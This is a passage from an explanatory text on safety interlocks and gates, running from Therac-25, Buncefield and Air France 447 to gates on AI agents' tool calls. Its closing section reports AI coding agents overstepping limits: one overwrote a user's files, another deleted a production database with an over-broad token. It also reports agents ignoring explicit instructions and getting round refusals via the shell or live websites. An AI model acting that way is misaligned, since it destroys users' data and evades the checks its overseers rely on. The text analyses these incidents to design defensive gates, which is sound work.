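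The panel also recommended strengthening the financial incentives on NATS, which expected a penalty of about £1.8 million, around 2 per cent of the total cost. A company that pays such a small share of *C* has little financial reason to avoid false blocks. NATS replied that a much larger penalty could discourage it from delaying flights for safety. The panel disagreed because safety was already firmly established in the company's culture, its licence and the law.

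NATS estimated that entering 80 per cent of the normal volume by hand would take about 200 extra people, cost £10.75 million a year and produce more errors. The panel accepted that the extra staff weren't justified. Quarantining a bad plan looks like a much better investment than hiring them.

### Handover: Air France 447

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so an autopilot usually hands control to the pilots when its instrument readings are unreliable. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic after such a handover, and all 228 people on board died.

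The A330 measures its airspeed with three probes that face the oncoming air. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, ice crystals probably blocked them. The autopilot needs at least two airspeed sources it can treat as valid. When it lost them, at 2:10:05 a.m., it disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

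The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft had already stalled when the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

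The autopilot correctly stopped using the airspeed readings. Whether it should have handed control to the pilots depends on whether they were able to take over. According to BEA, a crew can do so only if the signs of the fault are noticeable and believable and the crew can identify the fault quickly. They must also have practised the immediate actions until these are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different response.

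The A330 met few of these conditions that night. The disconnection alarm was obvious, but the crew got no message that the airspeeds disagreed. The message screen showed a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the crew to think that flying too fast was the main danger. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back several times, and just before the continuous stall warning they indicated a slightly higher nose position. Neither co-pilot had been trained to handle unreliable airspeed or fly by hand at high altitude.

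The stall warning was fail-open. At measured speeds below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the warning went silent. To the crew, this sounded the same as not being in a stall. When the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he then pulled the nose up, and it stopped. A warning that can't complete its check should indicate that it is unavailable.

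Earlier handovers to the crew had gone better. BEA studied 13 cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed while cruising. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits, although no crew appears to have applied the official procedure. These cases are weak evidence that handing over was safe. If one in 20 such handovers ended in a crash, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing no crashes in 13. BEA also chose cases for which it had crew reports, which tends to exclude crashes.

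Under the procedure, pilots set a known pitch and engine thrust, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits without an airspeed reading. A program could probably do the same, since inertial sensors measure the aircraft's attitude without using the probes. When BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds after the disconnection with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. This suggests that holding pitch and thrust while keeping the wings level would have given the crew time to find the fault. On this flight, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right for at most 61. The longest continuous loss of airspeed readings in the earlier cases lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds, so a designer would need to show that the aircraft could safely hold pitch and thrust for at least that long.

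BEA's recommendations left the handover in place and aimed to make pilots better at it. BEA recommended that pilots regularly practice approaching and recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude, and it asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display. Training is worth having in any case, because some faults will leave the autopilot with too little data even to hold a steady attitude. But relying on it means pilots must correctly perform a rare task within seconds of a surprise.

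### Many handovers at once: Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A person who can take over one vehicle may be unable to handle a hundred. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

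The cars had a sensible reduced mode for this. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The requests backed up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

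Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or the waiting times, but made-up figures can show how quickly a queue could form. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute, four times the five they normally get. If a power cut affects all the cars at once and raises requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

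Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some of the stopped taxis were also blocking other taxis. Remote staff may need to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. In the threshold rule, *C* rises with every car that stops, because dozens of waiting taxis can hold up a fire engine, while one annoys a few drivers.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small, and was now adjusting them for its larger scale. Its main change was to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is reasonable because a single dark signal could be a camera fault, but if the whole district has lost power, the car's reading is very likely to be right. With *p* lower and *C* higher, fewer cars should stop to ask. But the same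 mistake could now affect the whole fleet without a person seeing it. Waymo did not say how often staff had refused a request or corrected a car's plan, so outsiders can't tell how many false permits the change might add.

The fix also covers only one kind of emergency. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

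Information about power cuts would not help in a flood, so a more general safeguard would limit how many cars can wait for an answer at once. When the queue reached the limit, the system would stop accepting new trips, and cars that could still move safely would pull out of traffic before asking for help. This would require enough places to park, and someone would still have to move any car already stuck in a junction.

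## Keeping the block independent, tested and working

A fallback is only useful if the gate detects the problem. A gate can be broken for months without anyone knowing, because people rarely attempt the action it blocks. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because its safety checks were part of the same software that set up the beam. At Buncefield, the switch that should have shut off the petrol was separate from the tank's gauge, but routine tests had left it unable to work.

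### From a keystroke to an overdose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with two kinds of beam. For shallow tumours it used electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, then evened out the X-rays with a thick filter. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron mode. A turntable moved each mode's equipment into the beam's path. Such a machine is dangerous if the strong current comes on while the target and filter are out of the beam's path.

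An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six known massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, pieced together what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files. The best-documented case is from Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, when a patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons in his back:

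1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, when she needed "e" for electrons.
2. The software looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that steer the beam, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. She pressed return through the other fields. When the cursor reached the bottom line, the software recorded the data entry as complete.
4. She saw her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom line, all within the 8 seconds.
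5. The software looked for edits only while setting the first magnet, so it kept the X-ray settings. A separate routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". She pressed "b" to turn the beam on.
7. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose of 6 units out of 202. The radiation had overwhelmed the chambers that measure the dose, so they gave a low reading.
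8. The display classed this as a pause, which one key could clear. She pressed "p" to proceed, and the beam came on again.

Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across. A whole-body dose of 1,000 rads can kill. The patient died five months later. In April, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

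The software held two records of the treatment mode, one for the beam and one for the turntable, and apparently never compared them. It did check the turntable's position, but another mistake could make it skip that check. A routine that ran several hundred times during each set-up added one to a counter, and the program checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter had a maximum of 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed a button when the counter was at zero, and a patient due to receive 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

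The Therac-20 had the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, each new class of students blew the machine's fuses, sometimes three times a week, and a physicist traced this to the unusual ways they corrected their typing. Nobody was hurt, because the protective circuits kept the beam off. Comparing the two machines is about as close to a controlled experiment as accidents allow, and it strongly favours keeping the protective circuits.

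AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. After the accidents, the company added a circuit that cuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does, and a separate sensor for the turntable. A Canadian regulator had asked for such a sensor in November 1985. The sensor probably wouldn't have saved the Tyler patients, because the turntable was where the screen showed it to be. The pulse circuit would have limited their dose, since it responds to the beam itself.

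### What independence requires

A gate is independent if a fault in the controller can't also disable the gate. It therefore needs its own sensors, logic and power supply, and must be able to stop the action without the controller's help. Manufacturers sometimes see this independence as waste. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to its Therac-25, and the manufacturer, AECL, called the interlock redundant.

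Computer security researchers had worked out further requirements more than a decade earlier. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to steal secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must resist tampering, every attempt must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

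These requirements apply to any gate:

| Requirement | On the petrol tank | On the Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sensors, logic and power | The interlock has its own level switch, relay and supply | The same software set up the beam and checked it |
| Every action passes the gate | No pipe leads around the valve | The program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass |
| The controller can't alter the gate | The control system can read the interlock's settings but not change them | The routines shared memory without proper coordination |
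| The gate is small enough to verify | A few relays or a short program do the work | The code for spreading the beam was too complex for an inspector to vouch for |

Anderson showed how GCOS III, a large commercial system of the time, fell short. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this limit whenever the operating system worked on the program's behalf. The operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also doubted the value of hiring experts to break in. Every known attempt had succeeded, but even a failed one would have shown only that those experts had found no way in.

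Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight design principles. One is "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, the chairman of Anderson's panel. It means that the gate should refuse everything except what a rule explicitly permits. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something valid, and someone complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, and nobody may notice.

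The Yakima counter broke this principle because zero meant that no check was needed. AECL repaired it by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on each pass. This stopped the counter from returning to zero, but a zero from any other cause would still have skipped the check. It would have been safer to keep the beam off until the program had recorded a successful check for that treatment.

Keeping the gate small limits what it can check. A relay can test whether a guard is shut, but not whether a robot's planned route is safe. One workaround is to let a complex program plan the route and have the gate check only whether the robot could still stop.

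### A simple controller in reserve

A radiation machine is safe with its beam off, but an aircraft needs control at every moment. The Simplex arrangement gives such a system two controllers. One is complex and performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. It might be a neural network. The other is simple and verified, and only has to keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the arrangement, which also has a monitor and a switch. In its basic form, the monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

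1. Take the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. Predict the system's state after one short time step under that command.
3. Test whether the simple controller could still keep the system within its safety limits from there.
4. If it could, let the command through. Otherwise, switch to the simple controller now.

The switch has to happen before the system reaches the limit. A robot that starts braking when it touches the wall has already crashed.

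The system starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe, and the monitor allows only steps that end in another such state. If the prediction, the sensor readings and the simple controller are all correct, the system stays in those states whatever the complex controller outputs, so nobody needs to verify the complex controller.

A later version does not need the simple controller to be correct. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the backup controller proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the monitor checks that the sequence ends in a permanently safe state. If a new sequence fails the check, the system can follow the last one that passed. In one test, simulated aircraft started in a ring, and the main controller steered each one towards the opposite side, which would have made them collide in the middle. The backup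 was a collision-avoidance program that its designers had mostly analysed for two aircraft at a time. The researchers treated both controllers as incorrect and relied on the check to keep the system safe.

### Ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters use a similar arrangement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Here the complex controller is the pilot, who may have started a dive too low or flown into a canyon with no way out. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a ground profile from stored elevation data. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests the system, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the profile. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the recovery as a roll to wings level followed by a 5g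 pull-up.

Suppose an F-16 is flying at 250 metres a second and descending at an angle of 30 degrees, so that it loses 125 metres of height every second. If the roll takes 1.5 seconds, it costs about 190 metres. In a 5g pull-up, gravity takes up about 1g, which leaves roughly 40 metres per second squared to bend the path upwards. At constant speed:

*radius of the curve = 250² / 40 ≈ 1,560 metres*

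*height lost in the pull-up = 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres*

The recovery needs about 400 metres, plus a safety margin. At 125 metres a second, 400 metres is a little over three seconds from impact, which leaves no time to ask anyone for approval.

Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the system starts a recovery only after the point at which a pilot would normally have pulled up. An unnecessary pull-up, which engineers call a nuisance, could spoil an attack or endanger other aircraft in a formation. Hobbs and Li order the requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". In one study of pilots' trust, a pilot thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off. A false block can therefore lead to deaths later, if pilots turn the system off and then fly a flight that needs it.

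Auto GCAS also must not act when its data are invalid. If the navigation system places the aircraft in the wrong valley, the ground profile is wrong too, and the system might pull up into another aircraft or fly into a hill. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* lists a requirement that there be no automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. The gate is therefore fail-open, which is probably the right choice, because the pilot avoids the ground without help on nearly every flight and a violent manoeuvre based on false data could cause a crash.

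A pilot who doesn't know that ground collision protection is off may take risks while relying on it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) includes sample requirements for a ground collision system. If the system detects a fault that could make it unsafe, it must enter a safe state defined for that fault, alert the crew and log the fault for maintenance. These steps don't help if the aircraft's position data is wrong but passes every validity check.

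Before the system entered service, Air Force and NASA teams flew it for 141 hours, during which it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The F-16 fleet received it in 2014, and Hobbs and Li report that it had since saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. The 98 per cent figure comes from the developer, so the record of rescues is better evidence.

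### The switch at Buncefield

The overflowing tank at Buncefield had an independent high-level switch, which should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines when the gauge stuck. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, which two British regulators published jointly in 2011, is the main official account of why the switch didn't close them.

The switch had a weight hanging inside the tank. If the petrol rose too high, the tank's floating lid would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet and trip the switch. A lever let technicians test the switch without filling the tank:

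- In the horizontal position, the switch worked normally.
- Raising the lever tripped the switch, as a high level would.
- Lowering the lever disabled the switch. This position existed because the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, where lowering the lever was the test.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor that installed the switch in July 2004 apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever stayed in the lower position after each test or could fall into it. A technician could raise the lever, hear the alarm, record a pass and leave the tank without protection.

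The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, and petrol was overflowing by 5.37. The explosion came just after 6.01. The control room's screen also had a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this.

According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, the tank's original switch could not be checked. The test lever was meant as an improvement, but it introduced a new way to fail. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. The pin is much better than a warning about the padlock because it works even if the technician has never read the manual.

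### Proof tests

A proof test is a periodic test meant to reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden until an emergency. The earlier calculation of failure probability assumed that each test finds every fault and leaves the equipment working. Buncefield shows why neither assumption is safe.

Suppose the yearly test of a valve finds only 90 per cent of dangerous faults, and the rest stay until an overhaul every ten years. For the valve whose failure probability came to 0.0088, the result becomes:

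*0.9 × 0.0088 + 0.1 × 0.088 ≈ 0.017*

This moves the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A test that doesn't measure the flow, for example, would miss a broken disc.

Suppose one test in 50 leaves the switch disabled until the next test. The switch is then out of action at least 2 per cent of the time, however often the technicians test it. Monthly tests would find other faults sooner but would also give the technicians twelve chances a year to leave the lever down.

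For the tank's interlock, a good test would therefore go like this:

1. Before touching anything, write down the position of the lever, the padlock and every bypass. If the lever is down, the interlock has failed, even if it then passes the test.
2. Trip the switch in a way that is as close as possible to a real high level. Lifting the weight is better than raising the lever, because it also tests the link between them.
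3. Check that the valve closes, that it closes in time and that the flow stops.
4. Put everything back, and have a second person inspect the lever and fit the padlock.
5. Record any fault found in step 1 or 3 as a failure, even if someone fixed it on the spot.

Testers can also record the wrong result. AECL sent the US regulator test data showing that its repair to the editing software didn't work, then later said that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. At Buncefield, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, maintenance tests showed the switch as working, but the operating staff disagreed. A disagreement like that should count as a fault until someone explains it.

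Software gates are easier to test. A payment company can send a forbidden payment to its own dummy account every hour and raise an alarm if the gate lets it through. The test payment has to take the same route as real ones, because testing a spare copy of the gate doesn't show whether the copy in use works.

### Fault injection

A proof test asks whether the gate works when its parts are sound. Fault injection breaks a part deliberately to see what the gate does. For the petrol tank, a test plan might include:

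| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Cut the wire to the level switch | The valve closes |
| Hold the gauge at 6 metres while the tank fills | The valve closes when the expected rise doesn't appear |
| Repeat old readings with new timestamps | The interlock rejects them because the sensor's counter hasn't changed |
| Turn off the interlock's power | A spring closes the valve |
| Prevent the valve from closing | An alarm sounds and the pump stops |

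Engineers should do this on a test rig or an empty tank, since some of the responses will be wrong the first time.

AECL did something similar after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers suspected one of the three small switches that reported the turntable's position, so they wired in the fault they suspected. They found that a single broken connection could make the position ambiguous and that a locking pin could extend when the turntable was far out of place. AECL corrected both problems and claimed that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. But the engineers had never reproduced the original fault, and Leveson and Turner think that software probably caused the overdose. Fault injection shows how a system responds to the faults that testers choose, and AECL did not include software errors.

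Random inputs can reach faults that nobody has listed. The Chicago students did this by accident, with typing mistakes that an experienced operator wouldn't make. Faults that depend on timing are still hard to hit. If an operator in Yakima pressed the button at a random moment with the turntable in the wrong position, the chance of a skipped check was about 1 in 256. A tester who tried this 100 times would miss the fault with a probability of:

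*(255/256)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68*

A tester would need about 770 tries for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault. AECL's quality manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

### Formal verification of a railway interlocking

Formal verification replaces samples with a proof that covers every case in a mathematical model. A railway junction makes a good example, because its rules are few and precise. Suppose the model records three facts: whether the points are locked, whether a train is on them and whether the signal is green. The points can move only while unlocked. The property to prove is:

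*always (train on the points → points locked)*

The arrow means "implies". The interlocking and the trains follow these rules:

- **Lock:** the interlocking may lock the points at any time.
- **Clear:** it may turn the signal green if the points are locked and no train is on them.
- **Enter:** a train may move onto the points if the signal is green, and the signal then turns red.
- **Leave:** a train on the points may leave them.
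- **Cancel:** the signaller may turn a green signal back to red.
- **Unlock:** the interlocking may unlock the points if the signal is red and no train is on them.

Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations. Starting with unlocked points, no train and a red signal, a model checker applies every rule that fits, then does the same to each new state until it finds no more:

| Points | Train on the points | Signal | What can happen next |
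|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | No | Red | Lock |
| Locked | No | Red | Clear or unlock |
| Locked | No | Green | Enter or cancel |
| Locked | Yes | Red | Leave |

The junction can reach only these four states, and in the one with a train on the points, they are locked. The property holds.

However, the model assumes that every train stops at a red signal. To make it more realistic, add a fourth fact, whether a train is too close to stop. A train can get that close while the signal is green, and it then enters the points whatever the signal shows. The checker now finds a sequence that breaks the property:

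1. The interlocking locks the points and clears the signal.
2. A train comes too close to stop.
3. The signaller cancels the route, and the signal turns red.
4. The signal is red and no train is on the points, so the interlocking unlocks them.
5. The train runs onto unlocked points.

The fix is to allow unlocking only when no train is too close to stop. Real interlockings do this with the timed delay described earlier. With the new rule, the junction can reach six of the 16 combinations, and the property holds in all of them.

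A real interlocking has too many states to list, but a program can take each rule and test whether it can lead from a state where the property holds to one where it doesn't. On its own, the property fails this test, because it doesn't rule out a train heading for unlocked points. The engineer has to add two supporting properties: the points are locked whenever the signal is green, and they are locked whenever a train is too close to stop. When all three properties hold, no rule can break any of them, so they continue to hold however long the junction runs.

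The same method would suit the Therac-25. The property to check would be that the beam is on only if its settings match the turntable's position. A checker that modelled the keyboard routine separately would have tried every order of events, including the eight-second edit.

The proof covers only the model. If the installed program differs from the model, or the waiting time is too short for a heavy train on wet rails, the points can still move under a train. In the model, "no train on the points" is a fact, but the real interlocking has to rely on a track circuit, which can fail, as the one near Fort Totten did. Formal verification is very good at finding logic errors, but checking the sensors still takes physical tests.

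### What to monitor in service

A gate that was sound when it entered service can deteriorate, or people can start working around it. The Competent Authority concluded that a few fairly simple measurements would have alerted Buncefield's managers to the underlying problems. For most gates, the useful ones are:

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Refusals | A sudden rise suggests a faulty sensor or controller, and a fall to zero may mean that the gate has stopped working |
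| False blocks | Preconditions that are too strict, which people will try to avoid |
| Bypass time | How long the system ran without protection |
| Overdue tests | Gates that are less reliable than the calculation assumed |
| Repeated faults | Equipment that fails more often than the design allowed for |

A fall in refusals is a sign that the block has failed only if refusals are normally common. If a payment gate usually refuses 20 payments a day and then refuses none for a week, it has almost certainly failed. A tank interlock may go ten years without having to act, so the operator has to rely on tests to find out whether it still works.

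Someone should investigate a sample of refusals to find out which were false blocks. On some days, one clinic's Therac-25 stopped about 40 times with dose-rate faults. The operator at Tyler said she had become insensitive to fault messages because most had nothing to do with patient safety. By the time the machine stopped after the overdose, a stop looked like routine trouble.

Even a short bypass can use up the allowed failure probability. The valve with a failure probability of 0.0088 can be out of service for only about 11 hours a year before it exceeds the SIL 2 limit of 0.01. A week's bypass raises the probability to about 0.028. At Buncefield, a busy petrol tank next to the one that overflowed had earlier run for at least nine months without a working high-level switch.

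An operator can't find false permits from the gate's log alone, because it records them as valid actions, but can find some by comparing the log with another record. If the tank's level history shows petrol above the switch's height and the log shows no trip, the switch failed, even if nothing overflowed. The same comparison is useful for a gate on an AI agent's tool calls, but that gate also needs its own audits.

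These comparisons require someone to keep records and read them. Therac-25 users asked AECL for a printed log to help them diagnose faults, and the company replied that the computer didn't have enough memory. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck 14 times between the end of August and the explosion, or about once a week. The supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge was sticking.

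## Blocking the actions of AI agents

An AI agent chooses its actions using the user's request, the files it has read and the replies from its tools. If a reply is missing or the model misreads it, every later action may be based on a mistake. Two accidents of this kind destroyed people's data, and a short check would have prevented each one.

### Two losses and their missing preconditions

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist can instead give the file the folder's name, so each file took the same name and replaced the one before it.

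The missing precondition was "the destination exists and is a folder". Another useful precondition is "no file of that name is already there". With that check, the first file would still have taken the wrong name, but the second could not have overwritten it, so Gupta would have lost nothing. If a gate can check only one of the two, the rule against overwriting is better, because it protects the files whatever went wrong earlier.

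A tool can also report a failure when the action worked. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated this with an agent that had to set up a customer account and send one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent that simply retried duplicated an action in 72 per cent of runs. Checking the account before each retry, and reusing the request's reference number, cut this to 20 per cent. Each figure comes from only 25 runs, but the difference is large.

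The second accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It had access to a token created for managing web domains, but the token worked for every operation at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the production database.

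According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Railway's interface required no confirmation and did not check which environment the volume belonged to. Railway also kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. The company recovered its data two days later.

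A gate at Railway could have allowed the deletion only if:

- no production service was using the volume; and
- a copy less than a day old existed somewhere else.

Either condition would have stopped the deletion, since the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. Both rely on the provider's records rather than on a guess like the agent's. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the agent's explanation that it had skipped basic checks and assumed the wrong environment. This explanation fits the facts but is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question.

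PocketOS's founder said the agent had instructions not to take destructive or irreversible actions without permission. Such instructions often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports about coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and the rest described a weakness. In 56 reports, the agent had not followed an explicit instruction. In 28 of those 56, the model no longer had the instruction because the software had condensed a long conversation to save space, so a more obedient model would not have helped.

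Many of these failures were silent. In 68 per cent of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the cases where the chance of recovery was known, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. People rarely post a report when an agent behaves well, so these figures don't measure how often agents damage files.

### Covering every route to the same effect

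The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request to Railway with curl, a general-purpose program for making web requests. A gate at Railway would have received the request whatever program sent it, while a gate on Cursor's file-editing tools would not have received it at all.

An agent may also try to work around a refusal. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This measure is much less selective than a gate, but it leaves fewer ways to get around it.

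For a coding agent, the easiest way around a block is usually the shell, which runs typed commands. The software around the model provides tools for reading and editing files, and can check each use of them. But the agent can also start almost any program through the shell, where those checks don't apply. If a check stops the file-reading tool from opening a file, the agent can print the same file with the shell command cat. Zhong and colleagues found this loophole in 77 of the 290 reports.

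Many developers try to block harmful actions by filtering the text of commands. To prevent deletions, a filter that blocks rm, the usual command for deleting files, must also block unlink, Python's os.remove and many other ways to delete files. The text of a command can also be a poor guide to its effect. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, because the shell replaces an unquoted tilde with the location of that directory.

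Checking an action's effect is more reliable. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that handles every read and write, whichever program requests it. It keeps the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and lists what changed, so the agent can undo the changes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time, the same as without YoloFS, and they asked the user fewer questions.

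Holding back changes would have saved Gupta's files. It doesn't help with leaks, because nobody can take back a password once an agent has sent it. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a program reads a sensitive file. YoloFS can hold back changes only to files on the user's computer. The PocketOS volume was on Railway's machines, so only Railway could have held back its deletion.

### A gate as a function

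When an agent works on a database, a gate can be a short program with no AI in it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define one as a function:

*gate(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or refuse*

The function reads the database but never changes it, and always returns the same result for the same inputs. If it rejects an action, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason.

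The researchers tested such gates on a simulated airline whose tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists but not that the airline's policy permits the cancellation. The agent gets the policy as written instructions. Whether it permits a cancellation depends on the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. With details chosen for illustration, a cancellation gate could work like this:

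1. If the tool is not "cancel reservation", leave the decision to the other gates.
2. Look up the reservation number given in the arguments. If it doesn't exist, refuse.
3. If the passenger has flown any part of the trip, refuse.
4. If the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, allow.
5. If the fare is business class, allow.
6. If the reservation includes insurance that covers cancellation for any reason, allow.
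7. Otherwise, refuse and give the reason.

Suppose a customer with an uninsured economy ticket says she booked it this morning, but the database shows that she booked it five days ago. An agent that believes her will call the tool. The gate will refuse at step 7 because its inputs don't include what she told the agent. The benchmark includes a similar task, in which a simulated customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while no group without them did so in more than 1 of 16.

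### What the airline gates achieved

Reddy and colleagues ran 50 tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Without gates, the model completed 29.6 per cent of runs correctly. In 78 per cent of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Adding four gates raised the success rate to 42.0 per cent. In a repeat with 15 new runs per task, the rate rose by almost the same amount, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent.

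With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the gates raised success from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent. The team ran that experiment only once, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may attempt fewer forbidden actions.

Refusing actions can raise the success rate because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. A forbidden cancellation makes the run fail permanently, but an agent whose request is refused can still find the right answer. Some of the gain may come from the reason given with the refusal, which works as a hint. The researchers did not test refusals without a reason.

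They also compared each refused action with the correct solution to the task:

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the policy forbids | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the session | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Changes that misprice bags or wrongly remove them | 42 | 2 (5%) |
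| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

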